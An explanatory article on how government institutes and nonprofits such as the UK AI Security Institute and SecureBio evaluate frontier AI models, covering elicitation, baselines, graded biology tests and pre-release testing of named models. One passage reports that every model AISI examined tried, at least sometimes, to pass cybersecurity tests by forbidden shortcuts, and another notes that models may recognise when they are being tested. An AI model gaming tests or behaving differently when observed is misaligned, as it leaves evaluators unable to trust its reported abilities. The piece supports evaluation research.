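# Outside evaluation of frontier AI models by domain experts and government bodies

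## What outside evaluation of an AI model is and who does it

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of tasks under known conditions, scores the answers, and draws a conclusion about what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train them run many evaluations themselves, before and after release. Outside evaluation is testing by somebody else, such as a government institute, a specialist nonprofit, a university department or a group of doctors.

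An internal test is one that a model's developer, the company that trained it, designs and runs itself. Internal testers can look at the training data and unfinished versions of the model, and they usually know which instructions bring out its best work, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Outside evaluators tend to see much less but have more freedom to choose what to look for. When they test before release, they typically work on a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model still in development, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI. They may therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

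### Rerunning, checking and designing

"Third-party testing" can mean three activities that produce quite different evidence. Suppose a developer asks its new model 200 questions about handling viruses, finds that the score is just below the company's own danger threshold, and announces that the model is fit for release.

An outsider could rerun the test with the same questions, prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, observes that reruns often reveal subtle but important faults, such as a mistake in how the developer ran the test or a score that changes a lot when someone slightly rewords the prompt. A rerun cannot reveal that the 200 questions were the wrong ones to ask.

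Checking a developer's claim about a model differs from testing the model, and may not involve using the model. The checker reads the documentation and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, the checker might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A reviewer who only reads the test's design will miss a bug that appears when the test runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The audits it proposes combine verification with evaluation and cover the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

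An outsider can also design a new test for the domain, with its own tasks, scoring rule and comparison group. For example, a virologist might think the real obstacle in a laboratory is working out why an experiment failed, and test for that. In the strict sense, outside evaluation means designing new tests. A new test can reveal an ability the developer never measured, whereas rerunning the developer's tests cannot, and reviewing documents can only give reason to suspect it. But the new result may not be comparable with the developer's, because two tests with "biology" in the title can measure different things.

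The Frontier Model Forum divides outside evaluation into two kinds by purpose. In "robustness" work, assessors test a developer's safety claims using methods they choose themselves. In "supplementation" work, a developer brings in specialists because its own staff lack the expertise or the time. The same group of biologists might do both in one year. Their supplementation work adds knowledge, but it is less clear that it adds independence.

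### The basic vocabulary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A school spelling test is a benchmark because every pupil gets the same words and the same marking. Once the whole class gets nearly full marks, the test no longer separates good spellers from very good ones. Evaluators call a benchmark that has reached this point saturated.

A score means little without a baseline, the score of a comparison group on the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote difficult questions in biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, these experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so a model that answers half the biology questions correctly has scored above the expert average.

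Those questions also form a held-out test, meaning that the evaluator keeps them from developers. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a public benchmark and its answers may end up in the training data. A model trained on the benchmark may then score higher than it would on new questions. AISI developed its two sets privately, with more than 280 open-ended questions in each.

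Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. Testers may reword instructions, supply tools, or let the model reason for longer, because a model can seem less capable than it is without this effort. However, tuning prompts on the same questions used to score the model can inflate its results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, therefore tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one part of the questions and report results only from another. It ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

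An agent is a model that is given tools and left to work through many steps by itself. A chatbot can tell a traveller which trains run on Friday, while an agent can open the booking site, compare the fares, buy the ticket and put it in the calendar. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because more can go wrong, both in the agent's work and in the test.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A helpful-only model is a version without the trained refusals. Evaluators want one because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model is able to answer, and if it is, a user who gets around the safeguards will get the answer. Some safeguards are outside the model and have to be handled separately. In August 2026, AISI described cybersecurity tests in which, as a trusted partner, it had the developers' external filters switched off to measure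 the models' underlying abilities.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary resources. To measure the uplift from a cooking app, one could give it to half of a group of beginners, let the other half search the web, and compare the bread they bake. AISI ran a similar study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that a bit more than half of the other group did. The study measured whether people could write feasible instructions, not whether they could follow them in a laboratory.

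NAAIMES calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation," but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" only for the whole exercise.

### Who the evaluators are

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), connects the new name with "a clearer, more focused remit". The institute tests models for skill in hacking, chemistry and biology, and for the ability to act without supervision. It also tests the strength of their safeguards and their effects on users. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, but *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until then the results had gone mainly to government and the AI companies, so the public had seen little of this work.

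The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name, it worked with the British to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, according to AISI's record of posts. In 2025 the US government refocused the center on national security. Hurel and colleagues quote a mandate that includes looking for security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

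The British and American institutes both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the guidance on elicitation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It and the two institutes have all dropped "safety" from their names. Testing has continued, with the institutes putting more emphasis on security and the network on the science of measurement.

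Specialist nonprofits usually focus on one kind of risk or one kind of measurement. SecureBio, which works on preventing catastrophic pandemics, has had practising scientists write tests of laboratory biology. Active Site ran a trial in which novices attempted real laboratory work with and without AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) estimates the longest task a model can complete alone, measured by how long the task takes a human, and AISI has adopted that method for its own cybersecurity results. Commercial firms also work in the field, and Hurel and colleagues mention Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity.

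Academics, clinicians and civic groups usually evaluate AI models without any agreement with the developer. They test the public product, which is the right thing to test for many questions. A doctor who wants to know whether a chatbot tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance cares about the version patients use, and so does an election group checking what it says about when polls close. But these evaluators cannot examine what the developer keeps private. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public products and public information, and argue that this is too little to support firm assurances about how a system behaves.

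### Why test from outside

The most common reason given for outside evaluation is that a developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own model is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An evaluator with no financial stake in the model can choose to study risks and report findings that are inconvenient for the developer.

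How independent an evaluation is in practice depends on the arrangement. When testing requires non-public access, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what gets published, according to the same paper. Governments also have their own interests. NIST (2026) writes that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, alongside sound measurement. That doesn't make CAISI's results wrong, but it is safer to describe them as "independent of the developer" than as "disinterested".

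The second argument is expertise, and the developers agree with it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where companies may lack the data or the knowledge. It also insists that outsiders complement internal testing but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their own systems in depth. These points are compatible, because a good test needs both someone who has spent years growing viruses and knows where beginners fail, and engineers who know how to get the most out of the model.

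To judge whether a model would help an attacker, an evaluator needs some idea of who the attackers are and what is holding them back. States collect this information and keep it secret. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists access to it among the particular advantages of a state evaluator. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. But AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers have to take part of the result on trust, the same complaint they had about the companies.

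Outside evaluation can also make models easier to compare. Each developer tests its own models in its own way, so a difference between two companies' figures may reflect a difference between their tests. Having one evaluator put several companies' models through the same tasks removes much of that problem, but NAAIMES warns that a prompt which suits one model may suit another badly, so identical treatment can itself mislead. Results from different evaluators are still hard to compare because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, no technical standards yet exist for tests of this kind. Evaluators also don't always aim to rank models or developers. AISI presented its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a picture of general trends and disclaimed any comparison of particular models or developers, although its later posts do compare models by name.

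AISI adds that regular testing lets a government learn what models can do early enough to prepare for it. This reason for outside evaluation does not depend on distrust of companies.

### Whether a test can certify a model as safe

In the same October 2024 post, AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The difficulty lies mainly in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that a more patient user with better tools would have succeeded. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much capability as a well-motivated attacker might.

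The institute has grown a great deal since then. Its main 2026 publications on evaluation neither repeat nor withdraw the sentence about certification, and they express more specific doubts. In February AISI reported that evaluators had yet to settle on best practice for testing whole AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. In May it called evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". The most serious doubt came in July, when AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute examined for cheating had, at least sometimes, tried to pass its cybersecurity tests by forbidden shortcuts. AISI reviews the transcripts by hand and vouches for its published results only "to the best of our knowledge", adding that pressure to work fast may make such checks difficult.

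The main concern in the 2024 post was that tests would make models look weaker than they are, but undetected cheating makes them look stronger. Evaluators now have to guard against errors in both directions, which puts them in a poor position to certify anything, so the caution still seems to stand in substance. Brundage and colleagues, who are outside the institute, have reached a similar view. They set out four levels of assurance that an audit might give, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

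## How the UK AI Security Institute builds a test

AISI described how it builds tests in the same October 2024 post where it warned against using them as certificates. It was less than a year old at the time, and it meant the post to start a conversation, without making firm recommendations. Two more posts from late 2024 explain how its staff write questions and mark answers. In later publications, AISI changed some of the steps, mainly how testers get a model's best work and how long they let it run.

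### From a route to harm to a test

The institute starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to harm. Suppose the worry is that a malicious beginner could use a chatbot to do laboratory work that normally takes years of training. Someone who knows laboratory work can list where beginners get stuck, such as choosing the wrong method, leaving out a step, or not knowing why an experiment failed. Each problem points to an ability that a test can measure, such as diagnosing a failed experiment. Without the list, a chatbot's high score on a biology exam would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know whether beginners lack the knowledge the exam covers.

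AISI's long-term goals also included setting "capability thresholds", levels of ability that should trigger action to reduce the risk, and deciding in advance which test results would count as crossing them. The early work was less orderly. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a September 2024 post by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explains that the institute developed its questions and risk models side by side, using each to inform the other.

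The risk model also affects the details of a test. If it concerns beginners, the prompts should sound like a beginner's, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations. Tests need to cover the whole risk model, since AISI found that performance could vary greatly between branches of cybersecurity. Because nobody can safely test large-scale harm, evaluators use stand-in tasks and need evidence from specialists that success on them is relevant to the real risk.

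Critics doubt that such evidence exists. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulation, argues that evaluations depend on assumptions that often cannot yet be justified: that the risk model is complete, that the stand-in tasks are valid, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It proposes that regulators make developers state and defend these assumptions, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. This rule would be very strict, because the paper itself holds that many of the assumptions could not be justified today. AISI had acknowledged much the same difficulties, so the disagreement is mostly about how to respond to them.

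### Four kinds of test and three tiers

AISI listed four kinds of test:

- In automated tests, a model answers many questions or writes longer plans, and software marks them. These tests are quick and cover a lot of ground, but they don't resemble real use, and AISI warned against drawing strong claims from them alone.
- In agent tests, the model often has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, which makes success easy to score.
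- In expert probing, usually called red teaming, specialists spend time with the model, either working through a set scenario or seeing how far it will go towards a broad goal. They learn a lot, but usually try each scenario only once.
- Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what evaluators want to know, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

AISI intended to use uplift studies to learn what level of ability matters in practice, and then check new models for that level with cheaper automated tests.

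There is little time to test a model before its release, so AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which worrying results from quick tests lead to slower tests.

| Tier | What testers do | What leads to it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | The starting point | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Elicitation by hand, a close look at particular successes and failures, some expert probing | Tier 1 suggests a relevant advance over the best earlier models | One to two weeks |
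| 3, elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes a human uplift study | A large jump in ability, or worrying findings in tier 2 | Several weeks |

The weakness of this scheme is that a dangerous model can look ordinary in the light, least accurate tests and so never get the better ones. AISI recognised the problem and called it an open question how well results in one tier predict results in the next. It described the tiers as a work in progress and an ideal end state, so they are not necessarily a record of how it tested every model.

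### Choosing people to compare with

AISI compares a new model with earlier models and with people. The risk model determines whether those people should be experts or novices, but evaluators still have many choices to make, such as how much time to give them and whether to allow web access. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that humans can do, while novices with little time are more like an ordinary user without AI. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend agreeing on the comparison group with the officials who will use the results, so that everyone knows beforehand whether a model beating that group would be a cause for concern.

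How participants are paid also affects the results. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when people received a basic fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer when a question looked too hard, then moved on. This lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. Before large experiments, the institute therefore asks colleagues how they would get the money without doing the work.

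### Getting the model's best work

Testers next do elicitation, which can include training the model further. They use practice tasks for this and save others for the final score. Ideally they would repeat elicitation for each kind of user, allowing only the tools that user would have. In 2024 the institute instead did it once, using every technique likely to help, which gives an estimate of what a highly skilled user could achieve. The score may therefore be too high for a risk model about beginners. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise, and argue that it may help predict what ordinary users will be able to do once they have today's specialist tools.

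Teams at the institute approached elicitation differently until July 2025, when AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* introduced a common checklist. The checklist includes running a pilot study and reporting both failed and successful attempts. The post cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more compute would have.

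Keeping practice and test tasks apart leaves fewer tasks for the final score. NAAIMES, the international network, suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it notes that the right split depends on the size of the set. With 280 questions, that would leave roughly 55 to 85 for the final score. A result of 50% on 70 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

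In the summer of 2026, AISI changed how it limits computing in its tests. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reported that a fixed token budget, a cap on how much text an agent may process during a task, can make agents look less capable than they are, especially newer ones. The institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how performance changes as the budget grows. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. These findings make the light tier of 2024 look riskier, because a test that uses little compute is likely to cut off the longest tasks, where a new model's advantage may lie.

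Larger budgets make each attempt more expensive, so AISI looked for ways to run fewer attempts. Evaluators repeat tasks because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. If it has answered a question correctly in all twenty attempts, another twenty will teach them little, while a question with mixed results may need more. In August 2026, AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the estimate is precise enough or more data no longer changes its uncertainty.

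In trials on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. An evaluator who had planned fewer attempts would save less. Stopping early is riskiest when success is very rare, because one success at a dangerous task may be the most important result of the test. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch contrasts this with testing every item the same number of times. AISI describes optstop as one possible method that it is still exploring.

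### Marking the chemistry and biology questions

AISI's private chemistry and biology questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, answers to such questions are usually 100 to 400 words long. Multiple-choice answers would be easier to mark, but a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others.

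For each question, experts write a rubric that describes a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect answer. People or models try the questions, and the writers revise whatever was unclear, usually two or three times. A common fault is that questions sound like an exam rather than something a user would ask.

A language model marks most of the answers. In the December 2025 trends report, models usually attempt each question ten times, so a set of 280 questions gives 2,800 answers per model, far too many for experts to read. The grading model has to follow the rubric without adding its own knowledge, and it marks refusals separately.

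The institute checks the grader against human experts, who typically mark 50 of a new model's answers from each question set. The invented results below show how such a check works.

| | Grader: correct | Grader: partly correct | Grader: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: correct | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Experts: partly correct | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Experts: incorrect | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 |
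| Total | 24 | 13 | 13 | 50 |

The grader and the experts agree on 18 + 9 + 12 = 39 answers, or 78%. This percentage treats all disagreements alike, although confusing "correct" with "incorrect" is worse than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". The institute therefore uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that accounts for the order of the grades. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is about 0.79, within the range of 0.75 to 0.90 that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically see for finished question sets.

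Even so, this grader is too lenient, marking 24 answers as correct when the experts mark only 20, a difference of eight percentage points. If it were equally lenient with everyone, comparisons between models and people would still be roughly right. But if it were lenient only with models, a model exactly as good as the experts would seem to beat them by eight points. So the institute checks for bias as well as agreement. In 2024 it found no sign that graders favoured their own answers.

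*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) refines the method by proposing a statistical model that estimates the grader's biases and the tested model's performance together, with the uncertainty in each. The statistical model can include properties such as answer length, which would help to show whether the tested model scores well only because the grader gives long answers higher scores.

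Longer answers are harder to mark. *Long-Form Tasks*, a December 2024 post by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tasks in which a model writes complete laboratory instructions, which would take an expert several hours. The grader marks each answer ten times and AISI takes the median. In a harmless example from plant science, experts checked a small sample of the answers that the grader had judged feasible and lowered more than 70% of the grades. The grader had been lenient about a detail that the rubric required. It was unclear whether the detail mattered in practice, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of the instructions would have failed. The leniency still matters because AISI cares most about answers that appear feasible.

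### Partial credit and early warning

AISI wants tests to show progress before any model passes them, either through partial credit or by dividing hard tasks into smaller ones. Suppose successive models complete two, four, seven and then all ten parts of a task. If evaluators mark only complete success, the first three models score zero and the fourth comes as a surprise. Marking each part lets evaluators see the ability developing and gives them time to prepare.

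Each answer to a long-form task gets two scores. The main one runs from 0 to 10, and an answer must meet every requirement of the lower levels to reach a higher one. A score below 5 means something essential is missing and the instructions would not work. Pencharz and colleagues describe two answers that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With that component added, one would score 3 and the other 8. To tell such answers apart, the grader also gives a second score, with points for every requirement an answer meets, wherever it comes in the list.

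Partial credit can mislead people who read it as a measure of danger. An answer might earn most of the points and still be useless because it lacks one essential step. The main score better indicates whether the instructions would work today, while the points help show how close a model is to writing instructions that work.

### Writing the plan first

AISI prepares its analysis plan and a draft report before it sets up the model for testing. The plan includes the risk model, tasks, baselines, scoring rules, elicitation guidelines and the kinds of headline statements to expect. It leaves out the final prompts and settings because testers have to adapt those to the model.

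AISI calls this preregistration, a term from sciences such as medicine, where researchers commit to an analysis so that they can't choose a more convenient one after seeing the data. AISI gives more practical reasons for doing it, which are to get the team to agree on what the report will look like, to reduce the work during the short testing period, and to leave enough time for senior staff and outside advisers to check the quality. A plan can also guard against switching to a more convenient analysis, but outsiders can confirm that only if they can compare the plan with the finished report.

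### How models compare with the experts

In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported giving five models more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology. Three of the models did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

AISI reported that by December 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on its biology questions, and that their performance in chemistry was quickly catching up. The 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the top model score was about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points.

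The models' lead over experts was larger on questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Experts averaged 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so. On three tasks with questions that included photographs, experts averaged 42%, 48% and 64%, and models first overtook them only in mid-2025.

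AISI also had some model-written instructions tested in a real laboratory, which confirmed that they were feasible. Agents did less well at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences but struggled to complete a design. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That doesn't prove that the extra use helped, since the keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

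The trends report does not label individual models, so readers can't check any one model's scores. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which could make progress look slower than it was.

By late October 2026, AISI's blog had announced no newer scores on the two question sets, and the institute was testing other abilities. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test the institute built with SecureBio. Some developers of biological AI tools keep part of their method secret, sometimes to prevent misuse. ReproBAIT measures whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, secrecy would offer less protection.

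### What the international network agreed

Some of AISI's practices are now international guidance. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points that members of the network agreed on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report uncertainty. They should describe each test separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also consider other languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently in them. NIST called the agreement a "preliminary consensus".

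The guidance that followed in July is more detailed. NAAIMES calls preregistration best practice and defines it in almost the same words AISI used in 2024. It recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample of answers. It also recommends that evaluators keep complete logs, record whether safeguards were on, and report any sign that a model recognised it was being tested, because such a model might behave differently in ordinary use.

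But the guidance is about running existing automated tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, expert probing or human uplift studies. It also leaves out agent tests, although many of its recommendations apply to them. It mostly covers AISI's light tier. The network still has no common guidance for the slower tests, which AISI relied on for its more serious conclusions.

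AISI's procedure begins with risk models, but the network's members have not agreed that evaluations should use them. The objection is that some tests, such as public benchmarks, measure general performance and don't target a particular harm. The network also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test complete AI systems.

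Three members have since published answers to some of these questions, as AISI reported in July. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible, except for hazardous data and methods of getting around safeguards. Singapore's institute recommends testing complete systems in realistic environments. The French institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper if they find something. The network plans to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

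## Biology: SecureBio's expert-written tests

In its trends report, AISI doesn't say which model got which biology score. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit, also keeps several of its tests private, but it publishes scores for named models. It has explained how it wrote its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and reported in detail on several OpenAI models it tested before release.

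### Writing the Virology Capabilities Test

Virologists often have to work out why an experiment failed. They look at the cells, recall past failures and ask colleagues. Much of the knowledge they use is tacit, meaning that people learn it at the bench or in conversation and seldom write it down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style questions about facts miss this part of the work. Each VCT question therefore describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A similar question for bakers might show a dense loaf, give the recipe and oven temperature, and ask which changes would help.

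SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. It found some at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, because the project was hard to explain in a cold email. In all, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, of which 221 include an image.

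The VCT focuses on "dual-use" methods, which could help people develop vaccines or cause harm. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are all standard ones that researchers use every day. SecureBio argues that a model able to troubleshoot these could also troubleshoot more worrying methods. That seems plausible, but the test can't confirm it because SecureBio removed the most worrying material.

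VCT scores look low to anyone used to school exams. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a model has to select all the correct answers to a question. If a question had five statements to judge, random guessing would get the whole question right about once in 32 tries.

For the human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they considered themselves expert in and gave each of them only questions from those areas. This favored the virologists, because the models had to answer questions from every area. The virologists could also use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the project.

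### From 2025 to the latest scores

In 2025 the virologists averaged 22.1%, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%. No expert took the whole test, so the two figures come from different sets of questions. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% overall and beat 81% of the experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, also beat the median virologist, so people had been using models at this level for about a year before anyone had a test that could show it.

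Experts do surprisingly badly on questions from their own fields. Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at finding that consensus than it expected. Models are trained on papers, forums and patents from the whole field, so they may have learned something like the average opinion of hundreds of specialists. But a consensus can be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and it began to think about how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard. The problem gets worse as scores rise, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the answer key is wrong.

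Scores have kept rising in 2026. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54% in the summer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the newest figure, about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 is at about the same level on SecureBio's chart, where the expert baseline is now 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that makes shortcuts to the answer harder. This suggests that shortcuts don't explain much of the high score, unless the new version is easier in other ways.

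### A test for each skill

In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) explains that the group tries to measure one specific capability with each test. It can then combine the tests to cover a particular threat, and recombine them if the threat changes. Cai also points out that the VCT is limited because the model gets one message and gives one reply, while real users can ask follow-up questions and agents can do some of the work themselves. SecureBio has built several other tests since.

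| Test | What it measures | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 questions, most with images |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | Text questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | Text questions |
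| World-Class Bio (WCB) | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 96 open questions, marked with a rubric |
| ABC-Bench | Tasks that combine biology with software | Three agent tasks |
| ABLE | Using biological AI tools to design proteins | Nine agent tasks |
| BioTIER | Refusing hazardous requests and answering harmless ones | 542 prompts |

These tests are useful only as long as models haven't trained on them. SecureBio keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation and regularly checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. It forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so they can't target particular questions.

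SecureBio also does business with the companies it assesses. Two of its directors, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), report in *SecureBio AI*, a review of the previous year, that it licenses tests to several frontier developers and has supplied them with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the costs of an assessment, but it never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding in its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

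### A week with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the external filters that block biological requests, but the checkpoints still had their trained refusals, so they weren't helpful-only models. SecureBio ran the later checkpoint at least ten times on each of its four question sets, at a very high reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.5's score | Questions refused | Models that scored higher, leaving out refusals |
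|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% ± 0.3 | None | None |
| MBCT | 56.2% ± 0.5 | None | Claude Opus 4 |
| HPCT | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| WCB | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |

The error margins are so narrow that they almost certainly describe only how much the score changes when the model answers the same questions again. An equally good set of 322 different virology questions could easily have given a score several points higher or lower. With only 96 questions, as in World-Class Bio, the difference could be close to ten points. This matters more for claims like "the model can solve half of the problems that come up in a virology laboratory" than for comparisons between two models, since both models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

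GPT-5.5 outscored the human experts on all four tests, except for one expert on World-Class Bio who had answered just two questions. The experts often took only part of a test, so some individual comparisons rest on few questions.

The results on agent tasks were harder to interpret. ABC-Bench includes tasks on programming a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders to catch dangerous sequences. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and beat the median expert, but it set no records. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple software mistakes, such as submitting a script with the wrong indentation. On ABLE, the protein design test, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

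Three SecureBio biologists, all with doctorates and with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints to assess how willing the models were to answer risky questions and how much they knew. On risky topics, the models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much the models help novices, but the answers may still be useful to experienced people, who can do more with a general direction.

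The conversations revealed behavior that a set of questions would probably miss. When one of the biologists described a set of samples and a research aim, GPT-5.5 proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It also interpreted two figures from that study correctly. On another occasion, it misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out. These are single episodes. The experts also had trouble finding the limits of the models' knowledge because the models often refused questions in two of the experts' own fields. GPT-5.4 had different safeguards, which made it difficult to compare with GPT-5.5.

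SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and it said it was uncertain whether they would hold. In its conclusion, it was most concerned about experts, calling the models' potential to help them with sophisticated planning "a critical biosecurity consideration". Its evidence for this comes mainly from the conversations. The question sets show that GPT-5.5 knows a great deal, but they don't measure what an expert could do with it.

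### What to do with a refusal

Evaluators face an awkward choice about how to score refusals. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 55 right. Model B refuses 40 and gets 39 of the other 60 right.

| | Answered | Correct | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if refusals are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 55 | 55% | 55% |
| Model B | 60 | 39 | 39% | 65% |

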